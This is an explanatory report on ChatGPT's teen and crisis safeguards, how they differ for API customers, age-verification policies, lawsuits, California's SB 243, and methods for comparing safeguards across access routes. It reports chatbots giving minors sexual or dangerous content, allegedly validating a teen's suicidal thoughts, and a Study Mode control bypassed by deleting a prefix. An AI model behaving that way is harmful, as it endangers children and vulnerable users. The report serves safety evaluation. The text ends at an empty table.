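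OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once its user has verified their age, so a child who borrows a verified parent's account will probably keep getting the adult version. An OpenAI executive told The Indian Express (*ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*) that the company designed the teen version around the account, not the device, so family members who share a tablet need separate accounts.

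OpenAI announced in January 2026, in *Our approach to age prediction*, that it was starting to roll out age prediction. The teen version of ChatGPT followed on 18 August, and The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reported that the worldwide rollout should take two weeks. Notebookcheck pointed out in August that OpenAI's help page still listed age prediction as upcoming in the European Union. By late November, OpenAI had removed that notice and added a rule for Italy, where Persona may ask for both a selfie and an ID. Age prediction has therefore probably reached at least part of the EU, but OpenAI doesn't give a date.

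### How often the prediction is wrong

OpenAI says that age prediction "is not perfect" but hasn't disclosed its accuracy, as Felesteen's *كيف يُقدّر "شات جي بي تي" عمرك* noted in October. The best available figure comes second-hand from The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which reported in March 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. The same article put the number of under-18 users at about 100 million a week, so at that rate about 12 million of them would get the adult version. The current rate may differ.

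The software also mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version, some of whom saw the age check as an invasion of privacy. A system that acts on weaker signs of youth will flag more teenagers but also more adults. If ChatGPT had 900 million adult users, wrongly flagging 1% of them would affect nine million.

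In *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), OpenAI said it would default to the under-18 version of ChatGPT when it wasn't confident about someone's age. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a test report from the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, gives reason to doubt that this happens. Its testers registered accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT that they were 13. According to The Indian Express, they sent 982 prompts over a week, with references to middle school, puberty and needing a parent's permission. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

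*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, an academic study from February 2026, had also found that chatbots could estimate a user's age but took no action when they identified a child.

A week may be too short for software that relies partly on long-term habits, so Common Sense Media's result isn't an error rate. But it shows that a chatbot can reply as if the user is a child while the account still has adult settings. A parent and teenager can check the account's age category together under "Age" in the account settings. If the category is wrong, only the teenager can verify their age, as OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains.

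### What teens get and what parents control

The teen version of ChatGPT reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Teens can't turn this filter off. OpenAI also says ChatGPT shouldn't use romantic language with teens, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The app reminds teens to take breaks, warns them about uploading private images and shows them no ads.

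Parents get controls only if they create their own account and link it to the teenager's. They can then manage quiet hours, voice mode, image generation, saved memories and Study Mode, which guides a student through a problem instead of giving the answer. They can also decide whether OpenAI may use the teenager's conversations to improve its models, but they can't read those conversations. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* warns that some changes apply only to new chats. A teenager without a linked parent still gets the content protections, but nobody receives alerts.

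Some of these controls are easy to bypass. A parent can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in Study Mode. ChatGPT does this by putting "@study" in front of each message, and when Common Sense Media's testers deleted the prefix, it completed every assignment. With Study Mode off, ChatGPT usually suggested turning it on, but it still completed all 80 assignments that testers gave it. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of assignments.

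Alerts are harder for a parent to check. OpenAI says it may notify a linked parent when a teenager's conversations suggest suicide, self-harm, violence or an eating disorder. Common Sense Media linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts, and its testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders explicitly for up to an hour, but no alerts arrived. OpenAI later told the group that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. That may explain some of the failures, but other accounts had been linked for longer than that.

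In the group's wider tests, which ran for weeks, parents received four alerts. Two came before the teen version launched, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of testing on those subjects. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious one conversation is. Four alerts are too few to establish that, but the absence of an alert doesn't mean that nothing is wrong.

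### What OpenAI trained into Astra

Common Sense Media describes the teen product as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for some accounts. All of these are system-level safeguards. This description is more useful for tracing them than The Next Web's description of the product as a separate version of the chatbot.

OpenAI also trained some under-18 behaviour into Astra itself. When Astra has reason to treat the user as a minor, it should apply stricter limits to subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and age-restricted goods. It should also refuse romantic roleplay and avoid presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. If a teenager seems to need support, it should encourage them to talk to a trusted adult.

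| Protection in ChatGPT | Where it sits | What an API customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter answers for known or predicted minors | Trained into Astra | The same model, but no documented way to activate the behaviour |
| Age prediction | ChatGPT account | Nothing; the customer checks ages itself |
| Sensitive-content filter | ChatGPT setting | Nothing; the customer adds its own filter |
| Break reminders and image warnings | ChatGPT interface | Nothing; the customer builds them |
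| Quiet hours and parental alerts | Linked ChatGPT accounts | Nothing; the customer builds them |

OpenAI tested Astra on difficult examples in six areas: sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, and a combined category for age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six, with the largest gains on eating disorders and the combined category.

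OpenAI ran these tests with "U18 protections in place" but doesn't say which protections. It may only have told the model that the user was a minor. If so, an API customer who can pass on the same information might get similar results. If the content filters were also on, the test setup was closer to ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't report a matching run without the protections, so the scores don't show how Astra treats a 14-year-old it takes for an adult.

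### Can an API customer tell Astra that a user is a minor?

OpenAI's safety identifiers don't do this, because they don't show anyone's age.

OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* advises customers to use any technical measures that OpenAI "may provide" for particular groups of users, including minors. As of June 2026, the guidance didn't name an age setting or explain how a customer could turn on the teen behaviour. OpenAI may have added a setting with Astra, so customers should check the current API reference. The correct entry is "not stated" until they find one.

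A customer can write in its system prompt that every user is between 13 and 17. This might activate the trained behaviour, because Astra has to learn the user's age from somewhere and the system prompt is an obvious place to state it. The homework app's developer could test this by asking for a crash diet, a romantic story about the user and advice on buying vapes, both with and without that sentence in the system prompt. If the answers don't change, the developer should assume that its users are being treated as adults.

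Even a working age signal wouldn't suit every product. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out principles for users aged 13 to 17. A company that makes a toy for five-year-olds would need much stricter rules.

OpenAI leaves most of the remaining work to the customer. A customer that serves minors must take reasonable steps to keep the content safe and age-appropriate. These steps may include filters, monitoring, age checks and a way to escalate serious cases. OpenAI may audit the customer and suspend it for serious or repeated failures.

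Customers must also set up zero data retention before they process personal data from children under 13, or under the local age of digital consent if that is different. A reading app for ten-year-olds therefore can't send a child's personal data through file uploads or the Agents API. The app's own monitoring also matters more, because OpenAI keeps less data to review.

For filtering, customers can start with the rules in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). OpenAI wrote them, with advice from Common Sense Media and others, as prompts that turn a language model into a classifier. The first set covers violence, sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, roleplay and age-restricted goods. It has no separate rules for self-harm or emotional reliance, two of the areas in which OpenAI tests Astra, so customers would have to add those. OpenAI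 says the rules don't reflect all of its internal safeguards.

### Anthropic's and Google's rules

Anthropic has no teen version of Claude, and users of its consumer apps must confirm that they are at least 18 when they sign up. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says that the company looks for signs that a user is younger and disables the account if it finds them. An adult can get the account back by verifying their age through Yoti, an outside company, with a selfie, an ID or Yoti's own app. According to *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, Anthropic also uses age information from Apple's and Google's app stores on phones, and is introducing this check in stages across US states with new age-verification laws.

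A 15-year-old who can't open a Claude account can still use Claude through a tutoring app. *Updating our Usage Policy* explained that Anthropic would let organisations build products for minors on its API because minors could benefit from tutoring and test preparation. The organisations had to agree to add certain safety features and tell users that the product uses AI.

Anthropic lists the expected features in its guidelines for organisations serving minors: age verification, content filters, monitoring and advice for young users. It also says it may provide a child-safety system prompt, which the organisation should use alongside its own measures.

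A school can't assume that a tutoring app has an age check or a filter just because it runs on Claude. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* refers to these guidelines as safeguards that Anthropic "requires". But in the guidelines, Anthropic says that it will periodically audit organisations and may ask one to add the features if it has a high violation rate and hasn't already added them.

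Anthropic applies some child protection on every access route. It trains Claude to refuse requests that sexualise or endanger minors, and it monitors API use for violations. These measures protect children from people who might misuse Claude, but they don't necessarily make its answers suitable for a child who is using it. Anthropic also has less reason to test for that, since it has no teen version.

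Google estimates users' ages on some of its services. YouTube uses a model to decide whether someone is under 18, whatever birth date they gave, and applies its standard teen protections if so. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* describes a Google test in the United States that used search history, YouTube viewing and the age of the account.

Neither system shows what Gemini does when a teenager signs in, so parents should check Google's rules on Gemini teen accounts. A developer planning a children's product should first check whether the Gemini API terms allow it. Parents and developers shouldn't expect another company's app to receive Google's age estimate for someone's YouTube account.

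### The Kumma teddy bear

Children can use a model through another company's product, such as Kumma, a $99 teddy bear with a speaker inside, made by the Singapore company FoloToy. The bear used OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*. In November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported on Kumma and three other AI toys.

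The researchers also tested the bear with a model from Mistral, a French AI developer. Fox News' *Company restores AI teddy bear sales after safety scare* reports that with Mistral's model, the bear told testers where to find knives, pills and matches, and how to light a match. It also reports that with GPT-4o, the bear gave advice about kissing and, when prompted, explained adult sexual content in detail.

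Some coverage misses this distinction. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) links OpenAI's response to the advice about matches, which, according to Fox News, came from Mistral's model. The sexual content is therefore better evidence about GPT-4o than the advice about matches.

The testers were adults trying to find problems. AFP reported that they brought up "kink" themselves and that some conversations lasted up to an hour, so the results don't show how often a child would hear such things. But Kumma also asked a follow-up question about the user's own sexual preferences, and a children's toy should end that conversation no matter who started it.

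OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. It told Fox Business that its rules on protecting minors apply to every developer using its API, and that it monitors and enforces them (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*). But it suspended FoloToy only after PIRG raised the problem. OpenAI's monitoring may have missed the conversations, or OpenAI may have been unable to tell that they came from a child's toy.

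FoloToy's chief executive said the company had withdrawn Kumma and its other AI toys for an internal safety audit, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended*. The company later put the bear back on sale. Citing FoloToy's website, AFP reported that Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

OpenAI's suspension therefore cut FoloToy off from OpenAI's models but didn't keep Kumma off the market. PIRG's results for GPT-4o also don't show how the bear behaves with its new chatbot. Parents would need a new test, or at least an answer from FoloToy about which model and filters it uses now.

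### Who should protect the child?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the companies building on their models are "best positioned" to deal with the risks in their own products. Their claim is reasonable as far as knowing the audience goes. FoloToy knew that Kumma was for children, while OpenAI may have seen only text from an API account. A toy company can also set stricter rules for a five-year-old than OpenAI would want for every API customer.

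But FoloToy's knowledge of its audience didn't prevent the failure. A small company can't retrain GPT-4o, and it may not have anyone who knows how to write a good safety filter. OpenAI acknowledges that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules. Unlike a toy maker, OpenAI controls the model's training, has already developed teen behaviour for Astra and can cut off a customer. It also earns money when a children's product uses its API, so it is fair to expect it to do some of this work.

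Tom Siegel, who runs the institute behind Common Sense Media's report, said in an accompanying press release that the burden of making a risky product work for teens belongs with "its maker, not parents". He was talking about ChatGPT, which has a single maker. When a toy is built on an API, the model developer and the toy company can each say the other is responsible.

Making the AI developer responsible for everything would also have drawbacks. OpenAI would have to either estimate the ages of people who have no account with it, which means analysing more data about children, or treat every API user as a teenager, which would make the model less useful to hospitals and novelists.

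A documented under-18 setting would be better. The AI developer would train and test the behaviour, and the customer would turn it on for the whole product without identifying any child. FoloToy could have used it for every conversation. A careless company might leave it off, but OpenAI could ask new customers whether their product is for children and check the ones that say yes.

The setting would be less useful in an app for all ages, where the customer doesn't know which users are minors. The customer would have to check ages or apply the stricter behaviour to everyone. It is still better placed than the AI developer to choose, because it has the accounts and can ask users their age.

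## Checking protections for users in crisis

ChatGPT now offers adults an alert similar to the one for parents. Both alerts require a ChatGPT account. Someone who confides in a companion app built on the same model may get an equally careful answer, but any further response depends on the company that runs the app.

### The model's answer and the features around it

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT to respond to a user who says they want to die by refusing to give instructions for self-harm, calming the conversation and encouraging the user to get help. That behaviour should carry over to any app, API or cloud host that serves the same model.

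ChatGPT also has features that run outside the model. OpenAI said that in an earlier update it had trained the model to recognise distress, expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. Of these changes, an API customer would get only the training to recognise distress.

The hotline notice depends on the user's country. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (September 2025) listed 988 for the United States, Samaritans for the United Kingdom and findahelpline.com elsewhere. A model can mention a hotline on any route, but through an API it may not have the user's location.

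OpenAI said in October 2025 that it moved conversations showing signs of acute distress to its reasoning models or, if the user had chosen a faster option, to GPT-5 Instant. Those models are now old, and the routing may have changed. On the API, the customer's software specifies the model in each request, so that software would have to do any switching.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the alert for adults. A user nominates one adult in ChatGPT's settings, and that person has a week to accept. If software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation. If they agree it is serious, the contact gets a short message that self-harm came up, with a request to check in. The message does not include what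 the user wrote.

OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. That is fast for human review but could be too slow in an emergency, so the contact can't replace a crisis line. The feature also doesn't help people who never set it up, who may include those with nobody to nominate.

| Protection | In ChatGPT | For an API customer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained response to suicidal users | Yes | Yes, if the model is the same |
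| Local hotline notice | Yes | Customer builds it |
| Switching to another model | Yes, as of October 2025 | Customer builds it |
| Warning signs carried between conversations | Yes | Not stated |
| Alert to a parent or trusted contact | Yes, if the user has set it up | Customer builds it |
| Human review before an alert | Yes | Customer provides the staff |

The table does not show which protections Claude or Gemini have. To compare the apps, a reader would need to look for each protection in Anthropic's and Google's own documents and check whether it applies only to the app or also to the API.

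### How safety context works

A woman might tell ChatGPT on Monday that she doesn't expect to be alive at Christmas, then open a new chat on Thursday to get help with a letter asking her sister to take her cat. The letter would seem like an ordinary request unless ChatGPT had access to Monday's chat.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how a model trained for safety reasoning writes a "safety summary", a short factual note about an earlier warning sign. ChatGPT can use the note in a later conversation if it is relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and doesn't use them to personalise ordinary chats. Mental health experts helped OpenAI decide when to create a note and how long the model should consider it.

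These summaries are probably what OpenAI calls "safety context" in the Astra system card, since it used the same name in its May post about them.

OpenAI describes the summaries only as part of ChatGPT and doesn't name a route when it defines safety context in the card, so whether API customers get safety context is "not stated". There are practical reasons to doubt that they do. OpenAI can't tell that Monday's and Thursday's requests came from the same woman unless the customer's software identifies her. If the customer has zero data retention, OpenAI also shouldn't have Monday's text to summarise, though the customer could keep its own copy.

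An API customer could easily miss this limit. OpenAI says in its shorter launch summary that Astra is safer when the risk of harm comes from "the broader context rather than an explicit request", but doesn't mention safety context. For an API customer, the broader context may be only the text its software sends with the current request.

### How much the safeguards help

OpenAI tested how Astra handles self-harm both with and without safety context. In most of the tests, no single message revealed the danger. OpenAI reports "significant gains on all evaluation sets" and charts the scores. The difference between the scores with and without safety context roughly measures how much protection an API customer would have to replace.

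The May post has figures for older models. In long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's updates improved the rate of safe responses by 50%. Across separate conversations, the rate for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39%. The first gain could partly carry over to the API because OpenAI had changed the models' training, but the second probably depends on the summaries.

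OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so these percentages don't show how often the models still failed. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which would still be alarming, or from 60% to 90%.

OpenAI also rated the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. They scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A factual mistake in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations.

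Oregon's attorney general cites a less encouraging outside test of the app in a lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). Common Sense Media's testers sent ChatGPT for Teens more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, and in 25% of cases it offered no hotline, professional or other medical resource. The figure comes from an advocacy group and is quoted by one side in a court case, and it doesn't show how often real teenagers get such answers. But the testers used the teen product, which should have more safeguards than a bare API call.

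The app and the API can refer people to help at very different rates, as they did for the older ChatGPT-4o in the audit of delusional conversations. Readers should therefore check how the researchers accessed the model before applying a study of suicide-related answers to a product.

Conversation length also matters. After a teenager's death in 2025, OpenAI said its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025). Testing with one question per chat could therefore make a companion app look safer than it is, because people may talk to a companion for hours.

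### Raine v. OpenAI

The teenager was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had talked to GPT-4o in ChatGPT about suicide for months. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note.

Some of the family's allegations are about the software around the model. According to the complaint, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence, while ChatGPT continued the conversations. The family also says OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). If this is right, OpenAI's systems detected the danger, but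 the warnings didn't trigger an effective response.

In October 2025, the family added allegations about the model's own behaviour. Ostrovsky (2025) reported their claim that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in the months before Adam's death. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the family's case, describes two changes to OpenAI's rules for its models:

- Before May 2024, the rules told ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm. The new version told it to stay in the conversation but not to encourage or enable self-harm.
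- In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly weakened the second part to an instruction to "take care in risky situations".

Because these rules guide how OpenAI trains its models, any effect on GPT-4o could have reached API customers too.

The family presents both changes as the removal of a safeguard, but their argument is stronger for the second. A flat refusal can leave a suicidal person feeling rejected just after they have asked for help, and OpenAI's current approach keeps the conversation going while still refusing harmful details. Weakening a rule against encouraging self-harm, if OpenAI did that, is much harder to defend.

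OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 court filing, the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts years before he first used it (Claims Journal (2025)). Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's argument that his "misuse" of ChatGPT contributed to the harm.

ChatGPT could have referred Adam to help 100 times and still given the harmful answers his parents describe, so counting hotline referrals is a poor way to judge a chatbot unless someone also reads its other answers.

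The case is still undecided. In February 2026, a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death lawsuits in California, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026)). On 4 August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side against OpenAI and Microsoft (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). Hindustan Times' November round-up of the lawsuits mentions no verdict or settlement for the Raines.

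A newer case concerns the alerts OpenAI introduced after Adam's death. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, say that 23 days before he died in April 2026, he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that it never warned them (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026)). ChatGPT can alert only parents who have linked their accounts, so the court may need to establish whether the Habibs had linked theirs.

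State governments are suing as well. Eight attorneys general filed separate suits on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Oregon followed on 17 November, asking for stronger safeguards and at least $2 billion in damages (OPB, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026).

### What a companion app has to supply

Suppose the woman with the cat uses a companion app instead of ChatGPT, and a six-person company built the app on Astra through OpenAI's API. If she says outright that she wants to die, Astra's training should produce a careful answer, but the company has to provide nearly all the other protections.

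Astra can understand Thursday's letter only if the app keeps a record of Monday's warning. The app could save a one-sentence note and add it to the system prompt of the user's next conversation. OpenAI's design is sensible to copy because a short note that expires exposes less of the user's private life than a permanent transcript. The company would still be storing very sensitive health information, so it should tell users and limit which employees can read the notes.

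The app also needs an up-to-date list of crisis services for every country where it has users. It is safer for the app to display the number than to rely on Astra, which might give one that doesn't work in the user's country. The company can ask users for their country when they sign up. Language isn't a reliable substitute, since an English speaker could be in Dublin or Delhi.

Escalation is harder for a small company. Suppose the app has 100,000 users in a week, 150 of whom are in serious danger. A classifier catches 90% of those 150 people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. All these numbers are made up for the example, but the result would be similar for any rare danger:

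| | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| In serious danger | 150 | 135 |
| Not in serious danger | 99,850 | about 999 |

Only about one in eight flagged users would be in serious danger. If the app alerted a relative every time, it would send nearly a thousand mistaken messages a week, and some would reveal private thoughts to people the users are afraid of. This is a strong reason to have a person check first, as OpenAI does. But the app would flag more than 1,100 cases a week, and six employees can't review every case within an hour, day and night.

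The company would do better to show a crisis notice to everyone the classifier flags, because a mistaken notice does little harm. It could keep human review for the most serious cases, or hire a specialist service to do the reviewing. If it can't arrange review at night, it should tell users, because someone who believes the app will call for help may not call anyone.

The company also has to decide how to check users' ages, because ChatGPT's age prediction won't run in its app. Age affects who should be alerted in a crisis, since an adult can choose a trusted contact, but an alert about a 14-year-old may need to go to a parent.

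Before launch, the company should test the whole app with conversations that last for hours and resume on another day. In one test, the user should mention suicide on the first day and make a harmless-looking request on the second. If Astra writes the letter about the cat without asking how the user is, the app's memory isn't working.

### What California requires

California law requires some of these protections. SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts some bots, including those used only for customer service.

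The law places the duties on the "operator", which it defines as whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. The six-person company is therefore the operator of its app, even though OpenAI trained the model. It can't meet its duties by citing the Astra system card.

As enacted, the law requires the operator of a companion chatbot to have a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm before the chatbot can talk to users. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website, so anyone assessing a companion app can check there first.

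If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is an AI. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images. A company that never asks users their age may therefore avoid some of the duties towards minors.

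From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law doesn't expressly require human review, alerts to relatives or a memory of earlier warning signs. The companion app could show the woman a hotline on Monday, as the law requires, and still help with the letter on Thursday without taking into account her earlier mention of Christmas.

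## Testing two routes to the same model

To find out whether ChatGPT would have handled the same conversations better than its own companion app, the six-person company would have to send the same prompts to both products and compare the answers. A customer can compare the developer's API with a cloud host in the same way, which is useful when neither company documents whether a safeguard runs on the cloud host.

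The right test depends on the question. A school choosing between ChatGPT and a homework app wants to know which gives students safer answers, so it should test each product as students will use it. A company that wants to know whether a particular filter runs on Bedrock has to keep everything else as similar as possible.

### How to run the comparison

1. Fix the model version. On an API, choose a dated version if there is one, because a name ending in "latest" may point to a different model next month. In an app, write down the model name on the screen and the date.
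2. Record the settings on each route, including the system prompt, tools, reasoning effort, region, subscription plan and any adjustable filters.
3. Write the prompts and the grading rules before seeing any answers.
4. Send each prompt to both routes at nearly the same time, in a new conversation.
5. Repeat each prompt at least three times on each route.
6. Record whether the model refused or a separate system blocked the request.
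7. Remove anything that identifies the route, then give the answers to graders in random order.

The prompts should be ones the model can answer without causing harm. To test a homework app's bullying filter, for example, a tester could ask for a cruel joke about an invented classmate. The test also needs ordinary questions, such as how to apologise to a classmate, because without them a route that refuses everything will look the safest. Lipphardt and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of sensitive statements would have been stronger if it had also included a set of harmless ones.

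The sixth step is easy to get wrong when software collects the answers. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, the researchers reran failed or incomplete outputs where they could. That was reasonable for a study of flattery, but in a safeguard test, a failed output may be the block the tester is looking for. The tester should keep the first result and any error code, and count network failures separately.

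Hiding the route from graders also takes work. Wang and colleagues converted the apps' formatted answers to plain text before scoring them, but length can still reveal the route. In Lipphardt and colleagues' test, ChatGPT's web answers were about twice as long as its API answers, while Gemini's API answers were about a third longer than its web answers. Asking graders to guess the route at the end would show whether the blinding worked.

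### What else can cause a difference

| Possible cause | How it can look like a safeguard | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A newer model refuses more | Match versions and test both routes together |
| System prompt | The app's instructions make answers more cautious | Add the published prompt to the API and retest |
| Account history | Earlier activity has tightened the checks | Use comparable new accounts with memory off |
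| Region | Local rules change what the service allows | Test from one place; record the server's region |
| Tools | Search results change the answer | Turn search off on both routes, then on |

Model version is the hardest of these to rule out. Lee and colleagues, for example, tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite through the API but Gemini 3.5 Flash in the app. Even when the names match, the model's behaviour may have changed between tests. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports that one GPT-5 API endpoint showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as good behaviour in August 2025, and roughly the reverse in October. The August results came from another project that used the same opening prompts. Someone who tested the API in August and the app in October could have mistaken this change for a difference between the routes.

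The gap between routes can also change. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In another round of tests, the API score was still about 75, but the web average was 5.5.

Researchers who track moderation over time have the same difficulty. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used an OpenAI model to approximate moderation on ChatGPT's website and switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 in August 2025. A jump in that month's results could therefore come from the new model rather than a new moderation policy.

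Copying an app's system prompt to the API may not help much. When Wang and colleagues tried this with publicly circulated versions of the prompts, the average gap in benchmark scores between the app and the API, regardless of which scored higher, shrank only from 6.5 to 6.4 percentage points. The copied prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, but the result is a reason not to assume that an API with the right instructions behaves like the app.

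Moderation can also vary by location. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues queried 15 models from 13 places in 12 languages and found that moderation varied most between places for political content. A tester in London who calls an API server in Ohio should therefore record both locations.

Comparing an API with a cloud host is easier in one respect, because the tester can send the same system prompt and settings to both, but the default filters still differ. A customer comparing OpenAI's API with Azure should test Azure's default configuration first, then the filter settings it plans to use.

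A filter error on only one route is often the most informative result, because it suggests a system-level safeguard. If both routes return ordinary answers but one is more cautious, almost any factor in the table could be the cause. The school can still use that result to choose a product, but the company asking about Bedrock can't conclude from it that a filter is missing.

Single messages also can't test enforcement that acts over days. They wouldn't show whether a reviewer would connect the three harmless-looking requests about the hospital, or whether an account would lose access after repeated warnings. To assess these safeguards, customers have to rely on documents and written answers unless the company agrees to a longer test.

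### How many prompts are enough

Suppose a developer's app gives safe responses to 98% of a set of test prompts, and a customer wants to know whether the API's rate is as low as 94%. At that rate, the API would give three times as many unsafe responses as the app (6% instead of 2%), but a small test could easily miss the difference.

Two choices determine the size of the test. The customer might accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when the routes are really the same, and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The second figure is the test's power. In the standard formula, these choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. The number of independent prompts needed on each route is:

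*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.94 × 0.06) ÷ (0.98 − 0.94)² ≈ 373

With 100 prompts on each route, the customer would detect the fall only about 30% of the time, so a result of "no significant difference" would be poor evidence that the API was as safe as the app. Smaller differences need much larger tests. Detecting a fall from 98% to 90% takes about 135 prompts on each route, but detecting a fall from 98% to 96% takes about 1,140.

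Answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, so repeating a prompt adds less information than sending a new one. If a customer sends 75 prompts five times each, and the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.5, the 375 answers carry about as much information as 125 independent ones, because 375 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 125.

Repeats are still useful because they show how much a route varies by itself. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) sent multiple-choice questions about social bias to ChatGPT and to OpenAI's API. With web search off, two API answers to the same question disagreed 8.9% of the time, two ChatGPT answers 10%, and an API answer and a ChatGPT answer 13%. Most of the disagreement between routes would therefore have occurred on a single route.

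Refusals were even less stable. Four of the bias questions produced a refusal, and three of those did so in only one run out of three. Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* starts from a similar case, in which Claude unexpectedly refused a question about climate change through the API. A single unexpected refusal is a good reason to run a test, but it may not happen again when the question is repeated.

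### What changes when the prompts match

The figure of 373 assumes that each route gets its own prompts. Sending the same prompts to both is usually better, because some prompts are harder than others and matching removes that source of variation. The analysis then depends on the prompts where the two routes gave different results. Here is an invented result for 400 prompts, with one graded result per route:

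| | API safe | API unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **App safe** | 374 | 18 |
| **App unsafe** | 2 | 6 |

The app responds safely to 392 prompts (98%) and the API to 376 (94%). Both routes give the same result on 380 prompts, so the comparison depends on the other 20. If the routes were equally safe, those 20 should split about evenly, but the app is safer on 18 and the API on 2. By McNemar's test, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about four times in 10,000.

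If the routes really disagreed at these rates, the customer would need only about 243 prompts, each sent to both routes, to reach the same 80% power. The reduction depends on how often the routes fail on the same prompts. If their failures were unrelated, the customer would need about as many prompts as before.

Encarnación and colleagues calculated that each benchmark needed at least 197 questions to detect a difference of roughly this size. That matches the formula for comparing one group with a fixed rate. Comparing two independent groups would require about 393 questions in each, though the number required here could be lower because the study used matched questions. They didn't claim that 197 was enough for every comparison.

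### What published comparisons have found

Few researchers have published comparisons of app and API safeguards. Most of the closest studies measure something else, such as accuracy or flattery, and none in this table tests a cloud host.

| Study | When tested | What it measured | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
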